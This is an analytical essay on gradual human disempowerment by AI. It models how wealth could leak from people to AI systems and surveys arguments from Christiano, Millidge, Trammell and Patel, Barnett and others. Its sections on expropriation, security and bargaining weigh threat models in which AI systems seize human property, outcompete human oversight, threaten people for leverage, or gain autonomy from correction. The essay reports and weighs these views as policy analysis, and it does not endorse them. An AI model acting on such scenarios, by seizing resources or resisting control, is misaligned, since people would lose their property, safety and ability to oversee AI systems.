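*r_H* and *r_A* are the returns on each side's wealth, after running costs such as electricity. Each year, people use up a fraction *c* of their wealth and a fraction *λ* of it passes to AI systems, including any gifts and bequests, while a fraction *τ* of AI wealth comes back to people through taxes and gifts. Taxes that people pay to a human government don't appear because they only move wealth between people.

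The table starts from 99% human ownership. Both sides earn the same return unless the row says otherwise.

| Assumption | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wealth grows 4 points faster | 93% | 64% | 0% |
| AI wealth grows 20 points faster | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| People consume 3% of their wealth a year | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| People consume 3%, and 1% of AI wealth returns to them | 97% | 93% | 33% |
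| 2% of human wealth leaks a year | 36% | 13% | 0% |
| 2% leaks, and 1% of AI wealth returns | 48% | 37% | 33% |

Leakage reduces the human share mostly early on, because it is proportional to human wealth, which is large at the start. A growth gap reduces it mostly later. If someone is able to collect it, a modest tax that flows back to people is enough to stop either kind of decline short of zero. If consumption is the only drain, the human share settles at *τ/c*, and a tax that matched the 3% consumption rate would end the decline. If leakage is the only drain, the share settles at *τ/(τ + λ)*.

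### Why the share might hold

The case for stability is that *λ* and the growth gap are both close to zero. Owners collect the return on their capital whoever does the work, so a factory's shareholders don't lose their dividends when robots replace its staff. AI systems can't currently own property, so any surplus they create belongs to a person, company or state. If people have aligned agents as capable as any rival, those agents can invest their principals' money as well as an independent AI system could invest its own.

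Christiano (2019) states the last of these points precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can later use it for whatever they turn out to want, as they mostly can with money.

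The assumption supports an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources. The humans who control the other 99% could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy what the AI does. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans together should keep about 99%.

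Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument and accepts that it can fail. It fails if nobody knows how to align an agent without making it less competitive, since people would then have no equally good agent to do the copying. It also fails if people don't try. He worries in particular that people will hand resources to an unaligned AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The equations treat this as a gift, which counts towards *λ* even though nobody took anything.

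People may also care less about the distant future than an AI system does. Christiano thinks this reduces their influence once but doesn't change how it evolves afterwards. For example, if the owners of half of all human wealth spent it on themselves and left nothing, the ratio of human to AI wealth would drop from 99 to 49.5, and the human share from 99% to 98%. That seems too optimistic if each new generation has its own spenders, because the loss then recurs and human wealth grows more slowly than AI wealth.

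In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai raised a harder problem. An agent under its user's control has to respect the user's wishes, including mistaken ones, and some winning strategies may be too subtle for the user to understand. A rival agent without a user has neither handicap. Christiano replied that the user could give a very general instruction, roughly to make money and keep the user in control of it, and that the agent could then use everything its rivals know about which resources are worth having. This answers the worry about subtle strategies only if the user can trust the agent without following its reasoning. Otherwise people have to choose between oversight and growth, and any oversight that slows their investments widens the gap.

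### Wealth without workers

The online writer L Rudolf L argues that AI able to replace labour would make capital more powerful. Talent is hard to buy at present. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, started two years before SpaceX and had better funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has left it far behind. Investors can't easily recognise exceptional people, and many of those people don't want to be bought. An AI that does research well, by contrast, could be copied for anyone who can pay for the computing power. People who had capital when this became possible would keep their lead over everyone else, who would have almost no way to catch up.

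The human share might still not be stable. L Rudolf L shares the worry of Kulveit and colleagues that states will have less reason to treat people well once they no longer need them. People's property would then depend more on goodwill.

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, describes a similar entrenchment of wealth and responds to the economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because more capital has usually made workers scarcer relative to machines, which raised wages and lowered the return on capital. A third hammer, for example, adds little when there are only two hands to use it. If machines can do the workers' part too, that correction disappears and capital's share of income can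 rise towards 100%.

They then ask who would end up owning everything, and answer that it would be whoever starts out richest, saves the most, invests for long-run growth and can commit to keep doing so. Investing for long-run growth here means following the Kelly rule, which sets the size of each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. For a bet that doubles the stake with probability 60% and loses it otherwise, the Kelly stake is 20% of one's wealth, which gives average growth of about 2.0% per bet. A cautious investor who stakes 5% would average growth of about 0.9%, and a reckless one who stakes 60% would lose an average of about 8%.

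The cautious investor here sees the same bets and gets the same advice as the one who follows the rule, but she dislikes risk more. If humans held 99% of wealth and staked 5% of theirs on each bet while AI systems staked 20%, the two shares would be equal after about 400 bets. So equal skill isn't enough to keep the human share stable. People would also have to be as patient and as tolerant of risk as the AI systems, which would be hard for someone supporting a family.

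Trammell and Patel apply their conditions to human heirs and charitable trusts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, points out that AI systems would meet these conditions better than any family could, if they could legally own capital. He accepts that the conclusion about human inequality follows from the premises, but says that several of those premises are unstated, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everybody respects their claims indefinitely. Without those unstated premises, the same mathematics implies that the human share goes to zero.

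In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht instead disputes the economics, arguing that capital's share can reach 100% only if labour becomes worthless or capital keeps growing without bound. For capital to keep growing, its return after depreciation must stay above what savers demand, perhaps 3% to 5% a year, however much capital there is. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, a chip that cost 100 and earned 32 in a year would return only 2% after depreciation. That is less than savers demand, so its owner would do better to spend the money.

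If Albrecht is right and accumulation stops at some finite level, workers keep part of the economy's income. Saved wages affect the human share in the same way as a flow back from AI systems. With 2% leakage, saved wages worth 0.5% of all wealth each year would hold the human share at 0.5/2.5 = 20%.

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to the essay with Patel, adds that some goods are "human-intrinsic", which weakens the argument that robots' owners must earn nearly everything. A live concert, for example, may lose its value for the audience if no human performs it. When one person pays another to sing, the money stays in human hands, but concerts can bring back wealth that has already passed to AI systems only if those systems buy tickets too.

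### Millidge's case against

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that human ownership would not last by default, even in a peaceful world where humans begin by owning everything. He cites the European aristocracy as a precedent. It entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system, at a time when factories, canals and railways needed huge investment, but it lost its dominance within a century or two.

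He thinks the form of capital changed. The aristocrats owned farmland, which gave steady returns, while the new fortunes came from factories and mines, which grew much faster. Today's owners may be in a similar position. Trammell and Patel note that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that an ordinary house is close to useless for building or running robots. More data centres would not make a house in a Kansas City suburb more valuable.

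Millidge argues that the obvious remedy, an index fund that buys shares in every company on some list, can't really cover the whole economy because much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from companies too new to be on the list. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now, according to Trammell and Patel, and small investors mostly can't buy into them. If listed companies grew at 5% a year and private ones at 9%, the holdings of people who owned only listed shares would grow 4 percentage points a year more slowly than those of private firms' owners, who for now are also human.

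Millidge uses leakage to explain how AI systems could get their first capital. Suppose humans own all the computing power and three independent AI firms want to rent one unit each. The firms would earn 10, 7 and 4 from it. If a single owner knew these values, she could charge each firm its full value and collect 21. If she didn't know them and had to set one price, her best choice would be 7. Two firms would rent at that price, so she would collect 14 and the most productive firm would keep 3. If several owners competed until the price fell to 4, they would collect 12 in total and the firms would keep 9.

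Feudal landlords could take nearly everything because they knew what a field would yield. Owners in a fast-changing economy know much less about what their tenants can earn, and the tenants have a strong incentive to hide this from them. The tenants can then invest whatever earnings they keep.

How much this matters depends on how much of their share incumbents lose each generation. Millidge observes that even a 1% loss per "economic generation" compounds, and guesses that incumbents today keep less than half of new value. If they kept half of the total each generation, their share would fall to 3% after five generations. At a 1% loss, it would take 69 generations to halve, so we can conclude very little from the fact that they lose some of it.

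His guess is also based on an economy in which incumbents lose share to other people. When a founder with no money builds a company and keeps a third of it, existing investors' share of wealth falls but humanity's doesn't. Trammell and Patel expect this kind of turnover to end, because future entrepreneurs will be capital that somebody owns. Millidge expects it to continue with AI systems as the founders, so they disagree, in effect, about whether an AI entrepreneur would have an owner.

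### What happened to the landowners

British records only partly support the precedent. According to the historian Eric Evans, about 7,000 people out of 32 million owned more than 80% of the United Kingdom in 1873. Landowners had therefore kept their land through roughly a century of industrialisation, though it may have affected them in other ways.

Their wealth held up for some time after that. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses the value of the estates that hereditary peers left when they died. It finds that the decline began only after the First World War, and it finds no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland. Farmland had fallen in value from the 1870s, and older histories attribute the aristocracy's troubles to that fall. An earlier article on such estates, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth,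 1858–2018* (2022), dates the serious decline to the Second World War and reports a recovery from the 1980s. According to The Conversation, peers' average wealth in today's money fell from more than £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million.

This timing doesn't fit well with an explanation based on new industries. Peers declined along with the rich in general. The richest 1% of people in Britain held around 70% of personal wealth before 1914 and about 16% by 1980, and most of that fall happened in peacetime. The top rate of tax on estates was around 80% in the 1950s. Politics therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as bad investments, though Bond and Morton think high tax rates reduced declared estates largely by encouraging avoidance, in which case peers kept more wealth than the records show.

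The figures don't refute Millidge either, because he is arguing about shares and most of these figures are amounts. A family whose wealth stayed constant while the country's grew by 2% a year would lose almost two-thirds of its share in 50 years. The top 1% could also have held a steady 70% while industrialists replaced landowners within it. Hereditary peers are also not quite the same group as the old landowners, because successful brewers and manufacturers received titles too, and their fortunes would have raised the peers' average.

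So the history supports the claim that a ruling class can lose its position while its members stay comfortable, but gives much less support to the claim that growth in new sectors caused this on its own. Land could also become the best thing to own. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for no more than about 5% of world income today, but they expect that share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the planet. People who own land now, such as pasture in Montana, would then do very well if they had kept it.

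### If the new industrialists had worked for the old landlords

The aristocrats had no equivalent of an aligned agent. They could hire a steward to run an estate, but a talented engineer who saw how to build a better mill usually wanted to get rich himself. One commenter on Millidge's essay asked what would have happened if aristocrats who owned a given percentage of the capital had also commanded the same percentage of industrialists and workers, all devoted to enriching them. Such an aristocracy would have had little obvious reason to decline.

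Aligned agents would remove most of the leakage in the computing example. An agent that rented the unit for a human would pass on the surplus of 3, so it would go to another person instead of an AI system. Agents could also assess private firms that are too obscure for a small investor, and might do it cheaply enough to pool the savings of thousands of people. Human wealth would still grow more slowly because people consume and are cautious, and people could still choose to give some of it away.

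However, this reply requires nearly all AI systems to be aligned. If agents that serve nobody captured 0.1% of human wealth a year and reinvested it at a return 4 percentage points above what people earn, the human share would fall below half in roughly 90 years. Millidge therefore proposes to prevent such agents from arising by keeping long-term planning in human hands and allowing only AI systems that carry out bounded tasks or strictly follow human instructions. He sees little commercial reason to build independent agents. One might doubt this, since an agent that can pursue a goal for years without supervision would be worth a lot to an employer, and it may need little change to become independent.

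### When owners contribute nothing

Ownership also depends on other parties respecting it. Several critics cited by Mowshowitz think this dependence is the weakest part of the case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, compares a human property claim against superintelligent machines to waving a crayon-written note at the sea. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, finds it odd to imagine that AI with fantastic abilities would still obey property law as people understood it in 2025.

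Many owners who contribute nothing, such as retired teachers with pensions and children with inheritances, still have fairly safe property. It is safe because the people who enforce the law have pensions and children of their own, and because a government that robbed one group of savers would frighten the rest. AI systems that ran the courts and the police would not obviously have either reason to protect human property. They might want secure property rules if they held property themselves, but Mowshowitz notes that powerful groups have often taken a weaker group's wealth while respecting one another's. AI systems could easily draw the same kind of line between themselves and humans.

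A constant annual risk of expropriation lowers the expected human share as much as leakage at the same rate. If the risk is 1% a year, humans have a 37% chance of still holding their wealth after a century. But people could see leakage in the figures and have a century to react, whereas expropriation would not show in the figures until the year it happened.

Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power without being needed for production, because the ability to destroy things also gives people power. They mention engineered viruses, and hope that a milder form of this leverage could give ordinary people a say in lawmaking. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, he adds, states would have a strong reason to leave fewer people free. I think he is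 probably right about viruses, though people who could shut down power stations would be harder to ignore.

### Letting AI systems own property

In 2024 the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued for giving AI systems basic rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, mainly to protect humans. In their view, an AI system with goals of its own and no rights has little to lose from a conflict, because people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. People who realise this have a reason to strike first, and the AI system has a reason to expect that they will. If the two sides can make binding deals, both can gain from trade, and they would lose those gains in a conflict. Mowshowitz describes a related proposal by Guive Assadi to give AI systems a stake in the legal system.

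This argument is strongest while people can still sell their work. If that work became nearly worthless, AI systems would trade with people mostly for access to their property, and taking the property might then be cheaper than buying access to it.

Property rights would also let AI systems keep what they are paid, which present law prevents. Suppose human-owned capital earns 10% a year and the AI systems that manage it keep a tenth of that as pay. Humans would then transfer 1% of their wealth to AI systems each year, which would halve the human share in about 69 years if both sides invested equally well.

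Granting AI systems property rights could still be worthwhile. Suppose the risk of expropriation is 2% a year without these rights, and that granting them cuts it to 0.5% while creating the 1% leak. If humans start by owning everything, their expected share after 50 years is 37% without the rights and 47% with them. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the rights would reduce the risk by that much, or at all. A government could also limit the leak's effect by taxing what AI systems own and paying the proceeds to people. With a 1% leak, a 2% annual tax would hold the human share at two-thirds.

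Denying AI systems property rights doesn't guarantee that *λ* stays at zero, since an AI system could still control capital registered in a human's name. A government that wanted to keep capital under human control would have to check whether the registered owners could take the money out.

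## Whether a smaller share of a larger total harms people

People could lose most of their share of an economy and still be much richer than before. Suppose total output is 100, of which humans direct 90 and AI systems direct 10. Output then grows to 10,000, while the human share falls from 90% to 10% through leakage, faster AI growth or both. Humans now direct 1,000, about eleven times as much as before, and AI systems direct 9,000.

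Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for people holding a smaller share of a larger total. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs although the economy around them looks wealthy. In culture, relative disempowerment means that human culture flourishes at the margins of a culture that AI systems mostly produce, while absolute disempowerment means that people can no longer understand that culture or benefit from it.

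They call the cultural version of relative disempowerment "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they describe the economic version as an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls, because people could no longer direct resources towards the ends they choose. This judgement depends on what the outcome is compared with. People in the example have 910 more units than at the start, but 8,000 fewer than they would have if output had grown just as much and humans had kept their 90%.

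### When an AI gain is a human loss

Power-to, the capacity to achieve things, isn't zero-sum, so people can gain it even while AI systems gain more. According to Bales, whether an AI system's gain in power-to is somebody else's loss may depend on how the system gets it. An AI system that invents a better way of mining can leave everyone with more metal, whereas one that steals metal or takes the deposits that are easiest to reach leaves less for others.

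Whether a smaller share harms people may also depend on what the AI system later does with its power. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that planting trees or poisoning water changes other people's living conditions, sometimes for generations. For example, if AI systems fill a valley with data centres and use up its river, the farmers downstream lose their harvest, even though nobody has ordered them to do anything.

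How much people lose this way depends largely on how many resources the AI systems need for their goals. Systems with modest goals need modest resources, so Bales doubts that they would prevent people from living well, though he notes that very many of them could together strip an area of its resources. If more resources always help a system achieve its goal, it has no reason to stop acquiring them.

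### Land and other things that don't multiply

Land is an example of something people can lose without anyone stealing it. Suppose a country has 1,000 plots, and humans and AI systems each spend 5% of their resources on land. At first, humans bid 4.5 of the 5 units of resources spent on land and get 900 plots. Later, they bid 50 of 500 units and get 100 plots. The price of a plot has risen a hundredfold while human resources have grown only about elevenfold, so people can afford a ninth as much land as they could before.

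They may still be better off overall, because they have eleven times as much of everything else. In a standard economic model, people spend a fixed fraction *β* of their resources on land, and their real consumption is proportional to (other goods)^(1−*β*) × (land)^*β*. In the example, it changes by a factor of

$$11.1 \times 100^{-\beta}$$

If land takes 5% of people's spending (*β* = 5%), they consume almost nine times as much as before, and if it takes 30%, nearly three times as much. They lose overall only if land takes more than about 52%.

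That formula assumes that other goods can always make up for land, but they can't for people who have too little land to feed themselves. Suppose growing enough food takes 150 plots. If AI systems spend 5% of their resources on land, people can get 150 plots by spending 7.9% of theirs. If AI systems spend 50%, people have to spend 79%. If AI systems spend more than about 63%, people can't buy enough land even with everything they have. Their disempowerment is then absolute as well as relative, even though the economy is a hundred times larger than it was.

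People who already own land could keep it, and a farmer who chose to sell at a hundred times the old price would presumably be pleased. The main losers would be tenants and people born later without an inheritance. Owners could also lose if they had to pay a tax based on their land's market price.

Kulveit and colleagues expect similar competition for energy and raw materials. Energy is less fixed than land because people can build more power stations, but AI systems could still outbid households during shortages. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on if serving AI systems were more profitable. Meanwhile, anything that mainly requires thinking, such as making films, could become very cheap even as food became expensive.

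Some goods are scarce because their value depends on rank. Only one household can have the best view in town, however rich the town becomes. But people often care most about their rank among other people, and wealth held by AI systems doesn't change that rank. Someone who wants a bigger house than her neighbours loses nothing when an AI system builds a bigger one far away.

### Security and political standing

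Growth does little to protect people if their safety depends on relative strength. Suppose humans and AI systems fight, each side commits the same fraction of its resources, and the ratio formula for contests applies with *m* = 2. Humans would have about a 99% chance of winning before the growth and about a 1% chance after it, even though they would then have eleven times their original resources.

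Deterrence can depend more on absolute amounts. Bales suggests that if humans had sufficiently destructive weapons and could retaliate after an attack, Earth could be not worth seizing, even for self-interested AI systems that held the rest of the galaxy. An elevenfold increase in resources might help people build such a deterrent, but AI systems with 9,000 units could also devote more to defeating it.

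AI systems may have little to gain from attacking people. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that when resources expand greatly, seizing a much larger share becomes less valuable, because some wants can be satisfied and conflict is risky. Suppose a bloc of AI systems started with 10 units of resources and now holds 9,000 of a total of 10,000. It could try to seize the other 1,000, at some risk of falling back to 10. If it values every unit equally, attacking is worthwhile if that risk is below about 10%. If it values every doubling of its resources equally, attacking is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 1.5%.

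Bales adds that people could retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled or form alliances with some AI systems against others, so trade might serve an AI system better than force. But he cites research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many partners can make war more likely because each country depends less on any one partner. AI systems that could get nearly everything they needed from one another would lose little if a conflict ended their trade with humans.

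People's political standing could also weaken as they grew richer. If everyone pays tax at the same rate, people provide 90% of the government's revenue at the start of the example and 10% at the end. A tax strike that would have bankrupted the state at the start would cost it a tenth of its budget by the end. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. A state that needed neither would have less reason to do either.

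In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz is less convinced that taxes matter so much. He thinks ordinary people already have little effective influence, and that what they have comes mostly from their ability to rebel or stop working. But his view implies that people would lose influence when machines took over their work, however large their incomes.

### Power that nobody uses

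Another possible harm is domination, which can occur even if nobody takes anything. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another by having the power to interfere arbitrarily with them, whether or not that power is used. On this view, a landlord who can evict his tenant whenever he likes dominates her even if he is kind and never does it. She still has a reason to keep him happy. If her income rises elevenfold, she can furnish the flat better, but he can still evict her whenever he likes.

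The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI and argued that people should want to avoid domination even by friendly systems. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly dominate humans in this sense if they became capable and numerous enough and ran crucial military and economic systems. He allows an exception if some AI systems care about people and build institutions that limit what the others can do.

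Whether people are dominated depends on more than their share of control. On average, each person today has about an eight-billionth of all human power, and everyone else together could easily overwhelm her. Laws and courts protect her, as does the fact that other people rarely act together. Humans with 10% of resources might be free from domination if AI systems were divided and could not override the courts. Even with 68% by the arithmetic mean, as in world B, they could be at the mercy of whoever directed the army.

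Not everyone accepts that unused power is a harm in itself. Someone who cares only about how people's lives go could say that a kind landlord who never uses his power over his tenant has not harmed her. But that person would still have to count the chance that the landlord changes his mind or sells the building. The equivalent chance could be hard to estimate for AI systems that might update their software or change their goals.

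### What happened to the horses

The history of working horses is a test of the claim that growth protects those who contribute less and less to it. The economist Wassily Leontief used horses in 1966 to warn about the future of human workers. According to *learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the comparison was reassuring for a long time. A new railway reduced the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them from there. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

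By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85% from its peak because engines could do nearly all of a horse's work. The American economy grew enormously over the same period.

Comparative advantage did not save horses. The essay imagines a farmer with three acres to plough each day. A tractor can plough five acres a day or do 50 ton-miles of transport, and a horse can plough one acre or do 5 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor has time for an extra 10 ton-miles of transport. The horse is therefore still useful, but the farmer will keep it only if those 10 ton-miles earn more than the horse costs.

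Tractors also made horses cheaper to feed, and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In the comments, the essay's writer suggested that other costs of keeping a horse, such as shelter and the farmer's time, had not fallen similarly. People could face a similar problem if AI made most goods cheap but land expensive. Economic models in which workers can always return to producing without AI assume they would have somewhere to do it.

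*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons why people should do better than horses did. The first is that AI is not a perfect substitute for human labour. A perfect substitute would replace people at the same rate in every job, so an AI system that did the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of ten piano teachers. The second is that people can use new technology and equipment, such as tractors, and horses can't. The third is that people own the AI systems and will spend much of the extra income on things that other people make.

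The first reason is weaker than it looks. Tabarrok treats engines as close to perfect substitutes for horses, but early tractors were too clumsy to work between rows of growing crops, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. Horses kept some of the farm work for decades, then lost it as tractors improved. Tabarrok also concedes that imperfect substitution only guarantees that people produce more. Their wages could still fall if the goods they made became cheap enough. In a LessWrong discussion of his essay, *what about the horses*, a commenter added that the money needed to keep a worker alive might buy new AI systems that did the job better.

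Barnett (2025) makes the pessimistic case about pay in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. As Tabarrok describes it, Barnett's basic model treats AI labour as a perfect substitute for human labour, so adding AI systems affects wages just as adding workers would. If the total supply of labour grows a thousandfold and capital only tenfold, with technology unchanged and capital earning a third of income, wages fall to (10/1,000)^(1/3), or about 22% of their former level. Barnett acknowledges that faster innovation could more than offset this.

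Tabarrok's third reason points to the most important difference between people and horses, which is that horses owned nothing. In the example, human holdings rise elevenfold whatever happens to wages. But if a tenth of people owned all the capital and the rest lived on wages, nine people out of ten could end up in roughly the horses' position while average human wealth rose elevenfold. They would then depend on the owners, or on a government that taxed the owners and AI systems to support everyone else.

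### Barnett's defence of peaceful disempowerment

Barnett thinks wages could collapse, but he doesn't think a falling human share is necessarily bad. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he distinguishes violent disempowerment from a peaceful kind in which humans lose most of their relative wealth and influence but keep their property and rights. People could live on their assets, as retirees do, and trade with AI systems for mutual benefit. He borrows Millidge's comparison with the aristocracy but draws a more hopeful lesson, because most of the wealth industry created did not come at the aristocrats' expense.

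Barnett also argues that AI systems may deserve a share. People let children grow up, become independent and sometimes become powerful. If an AI system has the kind of mind that entitles a person to freedom, he sees no good reason to deny it that freedom just because it runs on silicon. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people whose parents could rewrite their preferences whenever they stopped being useful servants. Most people would be horrified, but he thinks this resembles how researchers talk about aligning AI.

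If he is right, a human share of 10% could be fair. Suppose 8 billion people share the world with 72 billion AI systems, each with the same claim to resources as a person. Dividing everything equally would give humans 10%. A human share of 90% would give each person 81 times as much as each AI system.

Barnett made the argument about peaceful trade in a comment on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. Others in the discussion asked what people could offer AI systems that did everything better. Barnett answered that people would have land, businesses and investments, and that laws would protect these as they protect individuals today. One critic replied that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because people would be writing the laws before AI systems became more powerful, but this doesn't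 settle whether AI systems would keep obeying them.

Mowshowitz expects competition to favour people who let their AI systems act on their own, so that ownership gradually stops giving people control. He therefore regards peaceful relative disempowerment as a stage on the way to something much worse, and doubts that humans would survive it for long. Barnett expects relations between people and AI systems to remain peaceful if people give the systems good enough reasons to cooperate, as he had argued earlier in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). This disagreement is mainly about what would happen, so someone who shared all of Barnett's moral views could still accept Mowshowitz's forecast.

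Another problem with the moral argument is that nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would be conscious. Barnett leans towards the view that meaningful preferences are enough to give a being moral claims, but a reader who thinks that only conscious experience matters could see a transfer of 90% of resources to unconscious machines as a terrible waste. Carlsmith's *the stakes of ai moral status* takes seriously the possibility that AI systems are moral patients, beings that matter in themselves, but a moral patient doesn't necessarily have a claim to power. Dogs have a claim not to be kicked, for example, but few people think they should direct part of the economy. Barnett would reply that advanced AI systems, unlike dogs, could make informed choices as adult humans do.

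The people who train AI systems also shape their preferences. One commenter on Barnett's post suggested that if Anthropic gave its model Claude legal rights and asked for them back, Claude would agree. Giving such a system property would in effect give more property to its developer. If shares were divided by headcount, a company could also enlarge the AI share by running another billion copies. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* objects that the emphasis on economic rights moves attention from the most vulnerable AI systems to the most powerful ones.

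Bales separates what AI systems would deserve once they existed from whether people should create them. If humans already lived among a much larger population of AI systems with moral status, it might be just for those systems to have most of the influence. It doesn't follow that people should want to bring about that situation. A couple might owe a tenth child as much as each of their other nine without having had a duty to have a tenth. Barnett himself accepts that people know far less about how AI systems would behave than about how children do, and he favours extending freedoms gradually.

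### How much the last unit is worth

The answer also depends on how quickly extra resources become less valuable as people have more of them. The table compares four value functions, which are rules that assign a value to each amount of resources. The last column shows how much of the value remains if humans end up with 10% of the larger economy instead of 90%.

| Value of holding *x* units | 90 of 100 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 9,000 of 10,000 | Value kept |
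|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* | 90 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| Logarithmic: ln(*x*/10) | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 68% |
| Bounded: *x*/(*x* + 50) | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Share only: *x*/total | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 11% |

With the bounded function, which can never exceed 1, humans lose almost nothing by having the smaller share. With the linear function, they lose nearly nine-tenths of what they could have had, or exactly nine-tenths compared with directing everything. The 68% for the logarithmic function depends on setting its value to zero at 10 units. The first three functions imply that people are better off than at the start. Only the last implies that they are worse off, and it suits goods such as land and military security better than food or medicine.

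Describing one person's preferences may take several of these functions. Her own comfort probably has steeply diminishing returns, since a thousandth pair of shoes adds very little. If she also wants as many happy people as possible to exist, each additional planet could be worth as much to her as the one before.

MacAskill's (2025) series *Better Futures*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers how good the future could be if humanity survives. Two of its essays, written with Fin Moorhouse, bear on the choice between value functions. One of them, *No Easy Eutopia*, calls a future mostly great if it is more than half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach, with extinction counting as zero. On a linear view, this requires using most of the resources within reach well. Those resources include about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky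 Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

On this view, humans with 10% of resources could not make the future mostly great by themselves, but AI systems could add value with the other 90%. If humans used their share perfectly, AI systems would need to use theirs only about 44% as well for the future to reach half its potential value (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5). A large human share wouldn't guarantee a good result. Forethought expects the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others. If humans kept 90% but used it 1% as well as possible, and AI systems wasted the rest, the future would have less than 1% of its potential value.

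Linear views also favour a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system. Many people find this hard to accept, which is a reason to think value has an upper limit. A limit on the value of the entire universe would make little difference, though, because everything humans could ever do may be tiny compared with the whole, and value would still rise almost linearly over such a small range. A small share is nearly enough only if the limit applies to humanity's own contribution and is fairly low.

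Even then, the result depends on how the view treats bad things. Suppose humans put their 1,000 units to good use, while AI systems spend 1% of their 9,000 units on something as bad as the human use is good, such as making other beings suffer, and the rest on things that don't matter. If we subtract the 90 bad units first and then apply the bounded function, the future is worth 910/960, or 0.95. If we apply the function to the good and bad units separately and then subtract, it is worth 0.95 − 0.64 = 0.31. Forethought finds separate treatment more natural and concludes that views on which a great future is easy to reach are probably wrong. That conclusion is about the moral value of everything that happens, so someone who cared only whether she and her family would live well could still reasonably be content with a 10% share.

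### Making a small share go further

People can also get more from a small share by trading with those who want different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few other people care about them as much. Similarly, one group might want a pleasant life in the Milky Way while another wants to create as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the first group kept this galaxy and the second took the others, both would get nearly everything they wanted.

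Humans would be in a good position to make such a deal if they mainly wanted Earth and AI systems mainly wanted computing power, which the AI systems could build elsewhere. Humans would be in a poor position if both sides wanted as much as possible of the same resources for different purposes. Forethought thinks large gains from trade are unlikely between groups with linear values, unless the same resources can serve both. For example, a society whose members were both blissful and wise might satisfy one group that values bliss and another that values wisdom.

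Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives more reason for hope about groups with linear values, because they might all value some of the same things. Suppose humans and nine groups of AI systems hold 1,000 units each. A unit spent on a group's private project is worth 1 to that group alone, while a unit spent on a shared project is worth 0.5 to every group. Each group acting alone would choose its private project and get 1,000. If all ten agreed to fund the shared project, each would get 5,000. Humans, with a tenth of the resources, would then get half the value, by their own standards, that they would get from spending all 10,000 units on their private project. The groups would need a way to enforce the agreement, since any one of them could gain by spending its units on its private project while still benefiting from what the others contributed.

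Parties that can bargain can also make threats. An AI system that knew people cared about animals could threaten to mistreat millions of them unless people handed over land. Forethought warns that those who hold the correct moral view might lose most of their resources this way even if nobody carried out a threat, partly because they may be less willing to make threats themselves. It isn't confident that a legal system could reliably prevent this. Without reliable legal protection, humans with 10% of resources might be unable to keep that share, let alone trade it for something better.

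## Where a decline could become irreversible

Humans who held only a tenth of the world's resources might win back a larger share, or they might lose that tenth too. The outcome depends largely on whether regaining resources becomes harder as the human share shrinks.

### Two models of decline

In a steady model, the human share *s* falls by the same fraction every year:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -k\,s$$

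With *k* = 0.02, as with a 2% leak of human wealth, the share halves about every 35 years, whether it starts at 0.8 or at 0.2. A policy that brings *k* down to zero stops the decline at whatever level the share has reached, and one that makes *k* negative reverses it. If people wait, they have more of the share to regain, but they can still start at any time.

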